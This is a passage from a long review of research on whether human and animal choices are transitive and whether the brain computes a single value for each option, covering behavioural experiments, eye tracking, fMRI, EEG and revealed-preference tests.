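### Cycles that the triangle inequality misses

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who had looked for Tversky's cycles and found few, argues that choice rates alone cannot show whether a person's preferences form cycles. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a hypothetical person who, a third of the time, prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Another third of the time the cycle is reversed, and for the rest the person ranks the options X, Y, Z. This person chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. Those rates satisfy both the weak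 rule and the triangle inequality, even though two-thirds of the person's preferences are cycles.

Birnbaum's remedy is to ask each question twice within a short session. He assumes that true preferences stay the same during the session, so any disagreement between the two answers must be a slip. If the slip rate is e, the two answers disagree 2e(1 − e) of the time, so 18% disagreement implies a slip rate of 10%. He then uses the slip rate for each pair to estimate how often true preferences form a cycle. He calls this the true and error model.

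Earlier experiments using this method had found little. *Risky decision making* tested for cycles that might arise if people recognise a plainly better gamble only when the comparison is simple, and found that "very few, if any" participants had them. In Birnbaum (2010), few people's choices fitted any rule like Tversky's threshold.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested new lotteries based on the same kind of paradox as three dice that beat one another in a cycle. In one trio, lottery X has equal chances of paying £15, £15 and £3, Y always pays £10, and Z has equal chances of paying £27, £5 and £5. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that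 a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, but more of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one this rule predicts.

Birnbaum tested 24 students over the internet on the four trios that had produced the most cycles. Each student answered every question 60 times across 30 short sessions, and he excluded two who answered almost at random. The most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the other 22, and 13 of them mostly preferred whichever lottery had the narrower range of prizes. But seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time.

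One of these seven students followed the predicted cycle about 95% of the time. Another followed it almost perfectly for two trios but chose transitively, just as reliably, for the other two. This student can't have been choosing the option more likely to win, because that rule produces a cycle in all four trios. Four others cycled in the opposite direction an estimated 8% to 33% of the time.

The seventh student mostly made transitive choices at first, then gave the same cyclic answers to every question in the last eight sessions. Over the whole experiment, this student's choice rates easily satisfied the triangle inequality in all four trios, with sums between 0.52 and 0.78. The true and error model did not fit this student well either, but eight sessions of identical cycles are hard to explain as slips.

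Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to distinguish real cycles from those caused by noise. People tend to decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when noise can most easily tip a choice, so a cycle caused by noise should include at least one slow choice. They reanalysed two sets of repeated choices between gambles, including those from *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, and called a choice fast if it took less than that person's median time. All the choices were fast in 54% of the violations of the weak rule in one set and 90% in the other. If speed were unrelated to cycling, only about one three-way cycle in eight would be all fast.

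Quick guessing would also produce fast cycles, so this first count is only suggestive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then applied a stricter criterion that combines response times with choice rates, and concluded that transitive preferences with any kind of noise could not explain a substantial proportion of the violations. In a typical cycle, people repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, but took the larger prize when offered the first and last gambles together. Tversky's students did the reverse, choosing the larger prize when the gambles differed slightly and the better chance of winning when they differed a lot.

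True cycles therefore seem to be real but uncommon. In ordinary tests without screening, they are hard to tell from chance. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022), healthy adults broke the triangle inequality significantly in five of 60 tests, when chance could account for about three. When experimenters choose lotteries that tend to elicit cycles, perhaps a third of people cycle some of the time, and very few cycle consistently. Nearly all this evidence comes from gambles for small sums.

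### Where the eyes go

Comparing options attribute by attribute never produces cycles if the differences are weighted linearly, so the rarity of cycles does not show that people first add up each option's worth. Tversky thought there were good reasons to compare attributes directly. Two applicants' intelligence scores are in the same units, so comparing them is easier than weighing one applicant's intelligence against the same applicant's emotional stability. A buyer choosing between two houses may decide that their differences in style and location cancel out, and then only has to ask whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

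To find out whether choosers work like this, researchers have to look at how they reach a choice. Perkins, Gillis and Rich (2024), in *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, trained two macaques to choose between drinks of sugar water. Two bars side by side on a screen represented each drink, one for its sweetness and the other for the probability of getting it. The colour of each bar indicated whether taller meant better or worse.

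Two bars are easier to compare when they follow the same rule than when one has to be mentally flipped. A monkey that first works out what each drink is worth should therefore have trouble when the two bars for one drink follow different rules. A monkey that compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability should instead have trouble when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, follow different rules. Perkins and colleagues compared these two arrangements, which contained the same number of bars of each kind.

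They first looked at choices in which one drink was better on both attributes and so was the right choice. Both monkeys made more mistakes when the same attribute followed different rules in the two drinks. When the mismatch was within a drink, there was "less or no deficit". The effect was much stronger in one monkey than in the other. Across all choices, including those where one drink was sweeter and the other more likely, the monkeys also chose less consistently when the same attribute was mismatched between drinks.

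The monkeys' eye movements fitted the same account. Before choosing, both monkeys shifted their gaze between bars for the same attribute, such as the two sweetness bars, more often than between the two bars of one drink. The monkeys made more shifts of both kinds when the choice was harder, but shifts between bars for the same attribute increased more. After a choice, when only the chosen drink was still on the screen, most shifts were between its two bars.

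The gaze evidence is weaker than the evidence from mistakes. The monkeys often chose after a single glance, so the comparison of gaze shifts before a choice rests on about 39% of one monkey's trials and 16% of the other's. The two bars of a drink were also next to each other, while the two drinks were further apart. A monkey might have taken in both bars with one look, which would hide some of the combining. But this would not explain why mismatched rules hurt more between drinks than within them.

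Perkins and colleagues conclude only that the monkeys relied at least in part on comparing the drinks attribute by attribute. The experiment does not rule out that the monkeys also computed a value for each drink and used both kinds of comparison.

### The same numbers in different pairs

In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) tested 112 people at Columbia University on a task that didn't depend on personal taste. Participants saw two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds per pair. They then picked the sequence with the higher average or, in half the trials, discarded the one with the lower average. They earned more money for better choices.

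Mezzadri and Woodford used the same two sequences in several versions and changed only which numbers appeared together. Here is a shortened example with three pairs:

| Version | Pairs (left, right) | Right minus left | Sum of differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar numbers together | (20, 25), (50, 55), (80, 71) | +5, +5, −9 | +1 |
| Numbers shifted | (20, 55), (50, 71), (80, 25) | +35, +21, −55 | +1 |

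The right-hand sequence wins by one in both versions, and each side contains the same numbers. Someone who kept a separate running total for each side should therefore do equally well on both, even if they misjudged large numbers or gave extreme ones too much weight. But participants were right 74% of the time when similar numbers appeared together and only 52–53% of the time, barely above chance, when the numbers were shifted.

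So the participants must have been comparing the numbers within each pair. Their imprecision could have come from treating differences of different sizes unevenly. If they squared each difference but kept its sign, the shifted version would come out at 1,225 + 441 − 3,025 = −1,359, a large margin for the wrong side. If they took square roots instead, the total would be about +3.1 for the right-hand side, because that side wins two of the three pairs. Depending on the numbers, either distortion can lead to the wrong choice. Alternatively, they may have judged every difference correctly on average, but with more random error when the difference was large. The shifted version contains large differences that nearly cancel, and the error in judging them would swamp the true gap of one.

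Mezzadri and Woodford fitted models to each person's choices. Models in which people treat differences unevenly best described 55–60% of participants, and models in which error grows with the difference best described 30–40%. Fewer than one in ten were best described by a model that adds up the differences with constant noise, and none by selective integration, in which people play down the smaller number in each pair. Models that combined uneven treatment with growing error then fitted most people best.

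The result is strong evidence against option-wise valuation in this task, but the task encourages attribute-wise comparison. Participants saw the numbers in pairs and never saw one whole sequence before the other, the kind of display that Tversky expected to have this effect. The macaques had more freedom, because both drinks stayed on the screen while they looked around.

### Values that drift

Another explanation for inconsistency is that each option has a value, but that value can change. On this view, people construct a value for a chocolate bar while they are deciding, rather than looking up a stored one, and it depends on what they have in mind at that moment. Seeing chips might remind someone that they want something salty, and saltiness could then affect their next few choices.

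A 2019 dataset from Akram Bakkour and colleagues can be used to test this idea. Thirty people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3, then made 210 choices between pairs. They took the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The usual explanation is random noise in recalling the values. If this were the only cause, the noise in one choice should be unrelated to the noise in the next.

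But the choices were related, as people who saw the same pair of snacks twice were more likely to make the same choice if the two occasions were close together. Researchers later applied an algorithm called Reval to these data. It starts from the prices that people gave, then raises the value of a snack each time they choose it and lowers the value of the snack they reject. The best-fitting change averaged $0.18 per choice. The updated values predicted choices better than the original prices did. They also predicted how long people took to choose, although the researchers had not used response times to fit them.

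Two results suggest that choosing changed the snacks' values, rather than gradually revealing fixed values that people had priced badly at the start. If the values were fixed, the order of the choices should not matter, and the algorithm should work equally well from the last choice to the first. It worked less well backwards. When the researchers simulated people with fixed values and ordinary noise, the best-fitting change was close to zero.

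The change need not come from choosing. The same researchers built a model in which a person gathers evidence about each snack in a series of samples, each similar to the ones before it. Choices never alter values in this model, yet applying Reval to its simulated choices gave the same kind of changes. Choosing a snack may make people like it more, or a lasting mood may affect several choices in a row. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

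People's choices between gambles also drift over time. In Birnbaum's experiment, 21 of the 22 students tended to change their answers more often between sessions that were further apart, significantly so for 15 of them. Drift is also a problem for the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, which treats the 20 answers to a question as independent draws from the same set of rankings. Birnbaum reports that the answers in Regenwetter's study were not independent, though other researchers have disputed his analysis.

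Choices based on values that drift but always rank the options still cannot violate the triangle inequality. In a stronger version of the idea, the pair of snacks on offer determines which attribute comes to mind. Chips beside a chocolate bar might make people think about salt, and chips beside nuts might make them think about fat. The values would then depend on the pair, and choices could form a steady cycle.

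### Explanations that predict the same behaviour

That stronger version is very hard to distinguish from attribute-wise comparison. Someone who builds a value for each snack, but gives salt more weight when the snacks differ a lot in saltiness, can make the same choices as someone who compares saltiness directly and exaggerates large differences. Their eye movements may also be the same, since both have to look at the saltiness of each snack to notice the difference.

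Birnbaum's student who began making cyclic choices late in the experiment might have adopted a new rule, started to care more about one feature of the lotteries, or switched to a different evaluator. All three changes would produce the same choices, so to find out whether the brain forms one value for each option before comparing them, researchers have to look for that value in the brain.

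## Brain imaging evidence for a single value signal

To look for value in the brain, researchers first need to measure how much each option is worth to the person in the scanner. Rangel and Clithero's *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice* describes three ways to do this. People can rate how much they would like each item or bid money for it, or researchers can infer its value from people's choices.

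Bids usually come from a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, which has only one bidder. A person with some cash names the most they would pay for a snack, and a computer draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person buys the snack at that price. Otherwise they keep the cash. People do best by bidding exactly what the snack is worth to them. Someone who values it at $2 but bids $3 may have to pay $2.50, and if they bid $1, they can't buy it at $1.50.

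Working back from choices requires a formula. For money that arrives later, the usual one is:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The constant k measures the person's impatience. If k is 0.01 per day, €5 in 100 days is worth €2.50 today. Researchers find the k that best predicts a person's choices and use it to calculate the value of every offer. Because the formula calculates one value for each whole offer, this method assumes option-wise valuation and so cannot test it.

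The researchers then build a *value regressor*, a prediction of how the BOLD signal would change over time if it followed value. Blood flow lags behind neural activity by several seconds, so the predicted signal rises after a delay following each offer, and it rises more when the offer is worth more. Software compares this prediction with the signal in each voxel, a cube of brain two or three millimetres across, and estimates how much the signal changes for each extra dollar of value. If this estimate is reliably above zero across participants, activity in the voxel correlates with value.

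Rangel and Clithero describe an early study by Hilke Plassmann and colleagues, who scanned hungry people while they bid for snacks. Activity in vmPFC and in an area on the upper outer side of the right frontal lobe rose with the bids. Tasty food might excite people whether or not they are working out what to pay for it, so the team also included trials in which people were told how much to bid.

### One area for many kinds of goods

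Chib and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, tested whether the brain uses a common currency for snacks, university souvenirs and monetary gambles. People first bid for the items and then, in the scanner, chose between a fixed reference item and a series of others. Activity in one area of vmPFC rose with the value of all three kinds of goods. The area was the same whether the reference was food, a souvenir or money, so the result did not depend on people comparing everything with money.

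Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined results from many experiments and concluded that a subregion of vmPFC/OFC is the main area that represents value on a common scale. However, their analysis covered only vmPFC and its neighbours. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, searched the whole brain, using 206 studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 mm, then checked whether the peaks clustered more than randomly placed ones would. They excluded results from analyses limited to a region chosen beforehand, since these would have exaggerated the evidence for the favoured regions.

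Bartra and colleagues also had to separate value from importance. Large gains and large losses both attract attention, so if an experiment offers only good things, a region that responds to anything important will appear to follow value. Rangel and Clithero cite a simple choice task in which the activity of neck and jaw muscles correlated with value, even though those muscles do not compute it.

Across the 206 studies, positive and negative correlations with value were each more common than chance would produce in some regions, including the anterior insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain) and parts of the striatum. Bartra and colleagues think these regions may respond to both very good and very bad outcomes. In vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum, the correlations were mostly positive. These positive correlations appeared for money and for basic rewards such as food,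 both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome.

This kind of analysis measures how well studies agree on the location of an effect, not its strength. It is therefore less affected by journals' tendency to publish positive results, which inflates estimates of strength more than it shifts locations.

*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis restricted to 24 studies that used the auction, with 731 participants. Activity rose with willingness to pay in the left vmPFC, in the ventral striatum on both sides, and in three areas on the right, including the anterior insula. The usual auction has no negative bids, so bids alone cannot show whether activity in the insula follows value or importance.

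The correlation between vmPFC activity and value is therefore hard to doubt, but it is less clear which value the activity tracks. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, point out that researchers use "subjective value" for the worth of a single outcome, the worth of a whole option, and the difference in worth between two options. If one option is always worth nothing, the value of the other option is the same as the difference between them.

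Chib's design has a similar problem. If the reference is always worth $2, options worth $3, $4 and $5 beat it by $1, $2 and $3, so any region whose activity tracks an option's total value will also track its advantage over the reference. A chooser who compared attributes using linear weights would arrive at the same advantage without computing a total value for either option. Comparing attributes is awkward in this design because a bag of crisps and a mug have few in common, but that also limits how far the result applies to choices between similar things.

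### Options with several parts

Two experiments tested whether the signal reflects a whole option or just one of its parts. In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, Seak, Volkmann and colleagues offered 24 people bundles of two milkshakes, one high in fat and low in sugar, the other high in sugar and low in fat. Someone might like 5 ml of the sugary shake exactly as much as 3 ml of it with 2 ml of the fatty one. Economists plot bundles that a person likes equally as points on an *indifference curve*. The person prefers every bundle on a higher curve to every bundle on a lower one.

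Before scanning, each person made 504 choices, which Seak and colleagues used to find five equally good bundles on each of three curves. In the scanner, people saw these bundles and sometimes bid for them. Activity in a region that responded only to fat would change along a curve as the mixture changed. Activity in a region that responded to the bundle's total worth would stay level along a curve and change between curves. The striatum, the midbrain and the middle part of OFC showed the second pattern.

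This is better evidence for a combined value than a correlation with price is, because it rules out a response to either milkshake alone. The finding that activity stayed level along each curve is weaker evidence, since a small difference could go undetected in 24 people. People also made their choices before scanning, so the scans show that the brain can combine the parts of an option, but not that it does so when people compare two options.

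In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) used more varied bundles, pairing foods and household goods with each other. Only 14 people took part, but each completed more than 900 trials over three days. They first bid up to $20 for the single items and the pairs. On average, a pair was worth about 83 cents plus 73% of each item's own value, so two items worth $5 each would bring a bid of about $8.13 together, not $10. The discount was largest for two of the same item, as economists would expect, because a second bag of crisps usually adds less value than the first.

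That discount is compatible with a single value signal, because the brain could still form one total for the pair. In the scanner, people chose between a sum of money and either a single item or a pair. Cross and colleagues found no region where activity followed the value of pairs more closely than the value of single items, or the reverse. Activity in the front part of vmPFC rose with the value of both single items and pairs.

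### A shared area and a shared code

Finding one area that responds to food, mugs and money does not show that the same neurons respond to all three. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so different neurons within it could respond to food and to mugs and still produce overlapping patches on a brain map.

Researchers can look for a shared code by training software to predict value from the pattern of activity across many voxels. If software trained on one kind of trial can also predict value on another kind, the two patterns must be alike. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) did this with lotteries that people either saw or heard described. Software trained on the visual trials could predict the value of spoken lotteries, and vice versa. This shows that the code does not depend on whether people see or hear the information, though the study used only lotteries.

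Cross and colleagues trained software on single items and tested it on pairs, then did the opposite. The software worked in both directions in five regions on the sides and upper inner surface of the frontal lobes. In vmPFC and OFC, it worked only when trained on items and tested on pairs, so the evidence for a shared code was weaker in the areas that matter most to the common currency hypothesis. They also cite earlier work that found separate patterns for the value of food and of consumer goods towards the underside of the frontal lobe, and a general pattern higher up. The brain may therefore contain both specific and general value signals.

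Even when food and mugs produce matching patterns of activity across voxels, they may be activating different neurons. This could happen if each voxel contained food neurons and mug neurons in similar proportions. Only recordings from single neurons can show whether the same cells respond to both.

A common currency also needs a fixed exchange rate. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* is sceptical of a common currency, but it describes an experiment in which activity at the back of vmPFC/OFC tracked the rate at which people traded money for views of attractive faces. This is closer to a currency than overlapping areas of brain activity are.

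Other experiments suggest that the scale of the value signal adjusts to the range of values on offer. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* (2014) compared sets of delayed payments whose values covered a narrow or a wide range. The signal rose more steeply with value when the range was narrow, so an extra dollar of value produced a larger increase in activity. This effect was reliable in the ventral striatum and in the posterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the back of the brain's inner surface.

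Cross and colleagues found something similar in vmPFC. An option's value relative to others of its type, single items or pairs, explained activity better than its dollar value did, and better than the difference between the offer and the alternative amount of money. The average bid was $3.34 for a single food and $5.96 for a pair, with standard deviations of $3.30 and $4.44. On this relative scale, a single food worth $4 is 0.2 standard deviations above average, and a pair worth $5 is 0.2 below. A readout that picked the higher signal would then take the $4 food over the $5 pair. People in this experiment never chose between an item and a pair, so it is an open question whether the brain puts the two on one scale for such a choice.

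### What else rises with value

Things that are worth more also tend to be pleasant surprises. When the offers on a trial are better than usual, the brain produces a *prediction error*, a signal for outcomes better or worse than expected, even before the person chooses. To separate this from value, Todd Hare and colleagues showed people a food and its price together with the result of an unrelated lottery. Rangel and Clithero report that activity in vmPFC followed the value of the food, while activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error. They call it puzzling that some experiments find a value signal in the ventral striatum and many others do not.

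In most experiments people try to get the best thing on offer, so the most valuable option is also the one that best serves their goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Brain activity mostly reflected how well an option fitted the goal, although a separate signal tracked reward. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* reports that vmPFC activity tracked how much more useful the chosen item was for the current goal than the rejected one, not how much money people thought the items were worth.

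Defenders of a common currency can accept these findings, because an option's value depends on a person's goals. But the findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that the brain stores a stable value for each good and retrieves it whenever the good appears.

Confidence is another possible explanation, because people can decide easily and feel sure when an offer is very good or very bad. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned 28 people while they considered offers that combined money with painful shocks. Activity in vmPFC followed an offer's value while people weighed it. When they committed to an answer, it followed their confidence and no longer followed value. An experiment that averaged over both stages would mix the value and confidence signals.

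Brain activity that reflects both money and confidence can be mistaken for an expected value signal. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports an experiment in which people made perceptual judgements for money. The confidence signal in vmPFC was strong when people could win money and broke down when they could win nothing or stood to lose. The region had at first seemed to combine the size of the stake with the person's confidence into an expected value, but closer analysis ruled this out.

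### Signals that look like deciding

A value signal could be present during a choice without influencing it. Many models of choice assume that the brain gathers noisy evidence for each option and responds when the total reaches a threshold, a process called *evidence accumulation*. If so, some brain signal should rise as the response approaches, and it should rise faster when the choice is easy. Researchers using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp many times a second, have reported such a signal.

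Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, recorded EEG while people chose between pairs of consumer goods. They found two separate signals. One reflected how much people liked the pair overall, and peaked about 0.7 seconds after the goods appeared. The other reflected how easy the choice was, and peaked more than half a second before the response. Evidence accumulation predicts a signal that climbs towards the response, but neither of these did.

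They then showed how the climb could appear by accident. Suppose the only activity is a burst 0.6 seconds after the person sees the goods. If the person responds after 0.7 seconds, the burst comes 0.1 seconds before the response. If they respond after 1.1 seconds, it comes 0.5 seconds before. When researchers line up the trials by the moment of response and average them, the bursts from quick, easy choices bunch together near the response and look like a steep climb, while those from slow, hard choices spread out and look like a gentle one.

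Frömer and colleagues reanalysed four earlier datasets, one on choices between snacks and three on visual judgements. The usual analysis showed activity climbing towards the response in all four. The climb was no longer significant in any dataset when a single model estimated activity tied to the stimulus and activity tied to the response together. Some accumulation might still be present, because activity after the stimulus in one dataset also fitted an accumulation account.

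The artefact weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that researchers had observed the brain turning values into choices. It concerns the timing of scalp signals, so it does not undermine the correlation between value and BOLD activity in vmPFC. The overall-liking signal also calls for caution, because it suggests that people react to how good the options are even when that reaction does not help them choose.

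Other evidence does connect value signals to choosing. *Mechanisms underlying cortical activity during value-guided choice* (2012) simulated a network of neurons that turns values into a choice and compared its activity with magnetic recordings from people's brains. Signals from parietal and prefrontal areas closely matched the simulation. Rangel and Clithero also cite BOLD evidence that vmPFC sends signals to areas whose activity fits an accumulation model. Imaging therefore supports a general correlate of value in vmPFC and, less consistently, in the ventral striatum, but it does not show that changing this signal would change the choice.

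### Testing both accounts on the same brains

Most imaging studies build their regressors from the value of each option and never test whether people compare options attribute by attribute. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024) tested both in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*. They scanned 35 people who chose between a smaller sum soon and €5 later, and between keeping money and sharing it with someone more socially distant from them.

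The option-wise model applied the formula with k to each offer and compared the two results. The attribute-wise model multiplied the difference in money by one weight and the difference in delay by another, and added the results. In the sharing task, social distance replaced delay. The models disagreed on about a quarter of the choices about delay and a fifth of those about sharing. When Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek tested the models on choices they had held back, the attribute-wise model predicted 80% of the delay choices correctly and the option-wise model 76%. The two models did equally well for sharing.

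Activity in the striatum correlated with strength of preference under both the attribute-wise and option-wise models, and neither model fitted the activity better on average. But people whose choices fitted one model better also tended to have striatal activity that fitted that model better. The correlations were 0.39 for delay and 0.44 for sharing, which are moderate and, with 35 people, imprecise. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek found this relationship only in the striatum, not in vmPFC.

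They conclude that the striatum reflects whichever strategy a person uses. A simpler explanation would be that it responds to how clear-cut a choice is, however the person reached it. The regressors measured how strongly a person preferred one option to the other, and the model that best predicts someone's choices will usually measure this best too, so the same correlations would appear.

The attribute-wise model used linear weights, so comparing totals would give exactly the same choices, apart from a constant preference for one side. The model comparison therefore tested linear weights against a curved formula for delay, not whether people compared attributes or totals. Eye movements give a little evidence of which method people used. In an earlier dataset, people whose choices fitted the attribute-wise model better tended to look back and forth more between matching attributes, but the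 correlation was only 0.21.

Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek also reanalysed an experiment in which 56 people took a placebo in one session and amisulpride, a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors, in another. The drug weakened whichever strategy a person had favoured on placebo, as would be expected if dopamine supported both ways of comparing. But the same pattern could arise without any drug effect, because people with an extreme result on one day tend to be closer to average on another. The analysis found no sign of this, though only a second placebo session could have ruled it out.

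## Brain imaging of people making inconsistent choices

Two studies scanned people whose choices conflicted and looked for brain activity that accompanied the conflicts. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010) concluded that the brain values a gamble differently depending on which gamble it is compared with. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the brain computes one value for each option, but noisily.

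### Five gambles in the scanner

Kalenscher and colleagues based their task on Tversky's. The five gambles ran in equal steps from A, a 0.29 chance of $500, to E, a 0.41 chance of $400, and their expected value rose from $145 to $164. People saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, mixed in with 240 other choices, and had four seconds to make each choice. At the end, the computer picked one choice at random and played out the gamble the person had taken, paying one euro for every $100. If it picked a choice between A and E, having taken A cost the person about 19 cents on average.

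Four of the 31 recruits moved their heads too much for usable scans. Kalenscher and colleagues classed 17 of the other 27 as intransitive. When two gambles were one step apart, these 17 mostly chose the larger prize. As the gambles grew further apart, they shifted towards the better chance of winning, as Tversky's students had. They could detect small differences in probability. In some of the other 240 choices, the two gambles had the same prize and differed only in probability, and everyone chose the better one every time, even when the difference was 0.03.

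One participant's choices formed a cycle in every set of three neighbouring gambles. The last column gives the sum in the triangle inequality.

| Gambles | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 100% | 80% | 5% | 1.75 |
| B, C, D | 80% | 90% | 11% | 1.59 |
| C, D, E | 90% | 85% | 25% | 1.50 |

All three sums are above 1, the limit for a mixture of transitive rankings. With 20 choices per pair, chance could easily raise a sum slightly above the limit, but it is very unlikely to raise one to 1.75.

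### A score that was bound to cycle

To look for these preferences in the brain, Kalenscher and colleagues scored each gamble separately against each gamble it could be paired with. The score was the log odds of choosing it, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of times the person chose it from that pair. The participant in the table took B over C 80% of the time, so B scored ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 against C. They took B over D only 11% of the time, so B scored −2.09 against D. The regressor on each trial was the chosen gamble's score against the other gamble.

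Activity rose with this score in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer side of the frontal lobe), the posterior parietal cortex and the putamen, which is part of the striatum. It fell with the score in vmPFC. Kalenscher and colleagues then averaged the activity in these areas over every set of three gambles. When people chose between two gambles in a set, activity in the first three areas was higher for the first gamble than for the second, higher for the second than for the third, and higher for the third than for the first. In vmPFC, all three differences were reversed. The researchers concluded that the value signals were intransitive.

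That cycle had to appear, because the scores came from the choices of 17 people selected for making cyclical choices. The scores therefore cycled too, as would activity in any area that follows them. The paper notes that such areas "will also exhibit intransitive activation patterns". An area that responded only to how sure people felt would pass the same test, since people are surest when they take a gamble they nearly always take. So would an area that only registered the outcome of the decision.

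A fairer test would compare the pair-dependent scores with one fixed value for each gamble, to see which better predicts activity in areas chosen beforehand. Without that comparison, the results don't rule out that the brain holds a transitive value for each gamble that a later step overrides. Kalenscher and colleagues also used a lenient threshold of 0.001, uncorrected for the thousands of voxels they tested, so some of the areas they reported may be false positives.

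They also looked for the attributes behind the cycles, using an additive difference model to estimate how much weight each person gave to prize and to probability at each distance between gambles. Prize had priority when the gambles were close together, and the right posterior insula was most active then. Probability had priority when they were far apart, and the posterior cingulate cortex was most active then.

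Since priority changed with distance, both areas might have been responding to distance itself. The control choices, where the gambles differed on only one attribute, gave evidence against this, because neither area responded differently to small and large gaps. But everyone found those choices obvious, so an area that responds to distance only when people have to make a trade-off would also have shown no difference there. The result also barely changed when Kalenscher and colleagues replaced the curved weights with straight ones. The scans therefore could not reveal the shape of the weights, which determines whether an additive difference model produces cycles.

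### How many of them really cycled

The imaging analysis depends on correctly identifying people with inconsistent preferences. Kalenscher and colleagues did this with their own index. They treated a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than 60% of the time, then found the smallest change to the person's choices that would remove every cycle. The index is that change as a share of the largest change anyone could need. They simulated 25,000 choosers who had consistent preferences but made errors, found that fewer than 5% scored above 0.3, and made 0.3 the cutoff.

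Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter objected that the index did not come from any model of how people choose. They reanalysed the data with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two models predict the same choices. Their baseline model allowed any choice rates, and they counted a factor above about 3.2 as strong evidence. Two of their models, a mixture of orderings and weak stochastic transitivity, were transitive. In two others, people could use threshold rules like that of Tversky's employer, either switching between several rules or sticking to one and making errors.

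The index had put 18 of 30 people above the cutoff. Brown and colleagues placed seven people in models that allow cycles and 14 in transitive models, and left nine undecided. The original study had counted 17 of 27 people above the cutoff. The commentary does not explain the difference, but the three extra people may be ones the original study dropped for moving their heads, which would spoil their scans but not their choice data.

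The index and the models sometimes gave very different results for the same person. One person scored 0.42, well above the cutoff, yet a mixture of transitive rankings predicted their choices 11 times better than the baseline. Another scored 0.30, right at the cutoff, and both transitive models predicted their choices more than 1,000 times worse than the baseline.

All nine undecided people came from the 18 with high scores. For seven of them, at least one transitive model remained plausible. The evidence against both transitive models was overwhelming for the other two, but Brown and colleagues left them unclassified because neither threshold model beat the baseline clearly enough. Of the seven people assigned to models that allow cycles, one also fitted a transitive mixture well. In total, there was strong evidence against both transitive models for eight of the 30 people. So about a quarter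 of the volunteers seem to have had intransitive preferences, even with gambles designed to produce cycles, whereas the original index suggested nearly two-thirds.

This also affects the brain maps, which were averaged over everyone classified as intransitive by the index. Brown and colleagues recommended repeating the imaging analysis with only the people clearly described by one of the models, and warned that this might require more volunteers.

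### Contradictions between budgets

Kurtz-David and colleagues studied a looser kind of inconsistency, which economists detect by watching what people buy as prices change. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, which applied the method to worms, explains it with two budgets. On Monday, say, a shopper has $8, oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1. On Tuesday the shopper again has $8, but oranges cost $1 and apples cost $2.

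Suppose the shopper spends $8 on three oranges and two apples on Monday, and $8 on two oranges and three apples on Tuesday. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $7, so the shopper revealed a preference for Monday's basket on Monday and for Tuesday's basket on Tuesday. No utility function can describe these choices, assuming that the shopper would always rather have more fruit.

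The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids such contradictions. If someone's purchases reveal that they prefer basket X to basket Y, either directly or through a chain of other baskets, they must never buy Y when X would have cost less. A set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. Economists have shown that with only two goods, any contradiction that runs through a longer chain includes a direct contradiction between two budgets. An experiment with two goods can therefore detect inconsistency, but it can't identify people whose preferences are inconsistent only across three options.

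In Kurtz-David and colleagues' experiment, people in a scanner divided tokens worth about $1.50 each between two accounts, X and Y. On each trial, a person saw a sloping line and moved a pointer to any spot on it. One spot might put 10 tokens in X and 35 in Y, another 45 in X and 10 in Y, and another about 25 in each. If the computer later picked that trial for payment, it also picked one of the accounts at random, and the person received the tokens in it. Each person did 108 trials with lines of different slopes and heights, so the number of tokens they had to give up in one account to get one more in the other kept changing.

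All 33 people violated GARP at least once. The median was 59 violations, compared with about 4,570 among 25,000 simulated choosers who picked spots at random. The counts are large because 108 choices make 5,778 pairs that could conflict. Even the least consistent person gave less to an account when its price went up.

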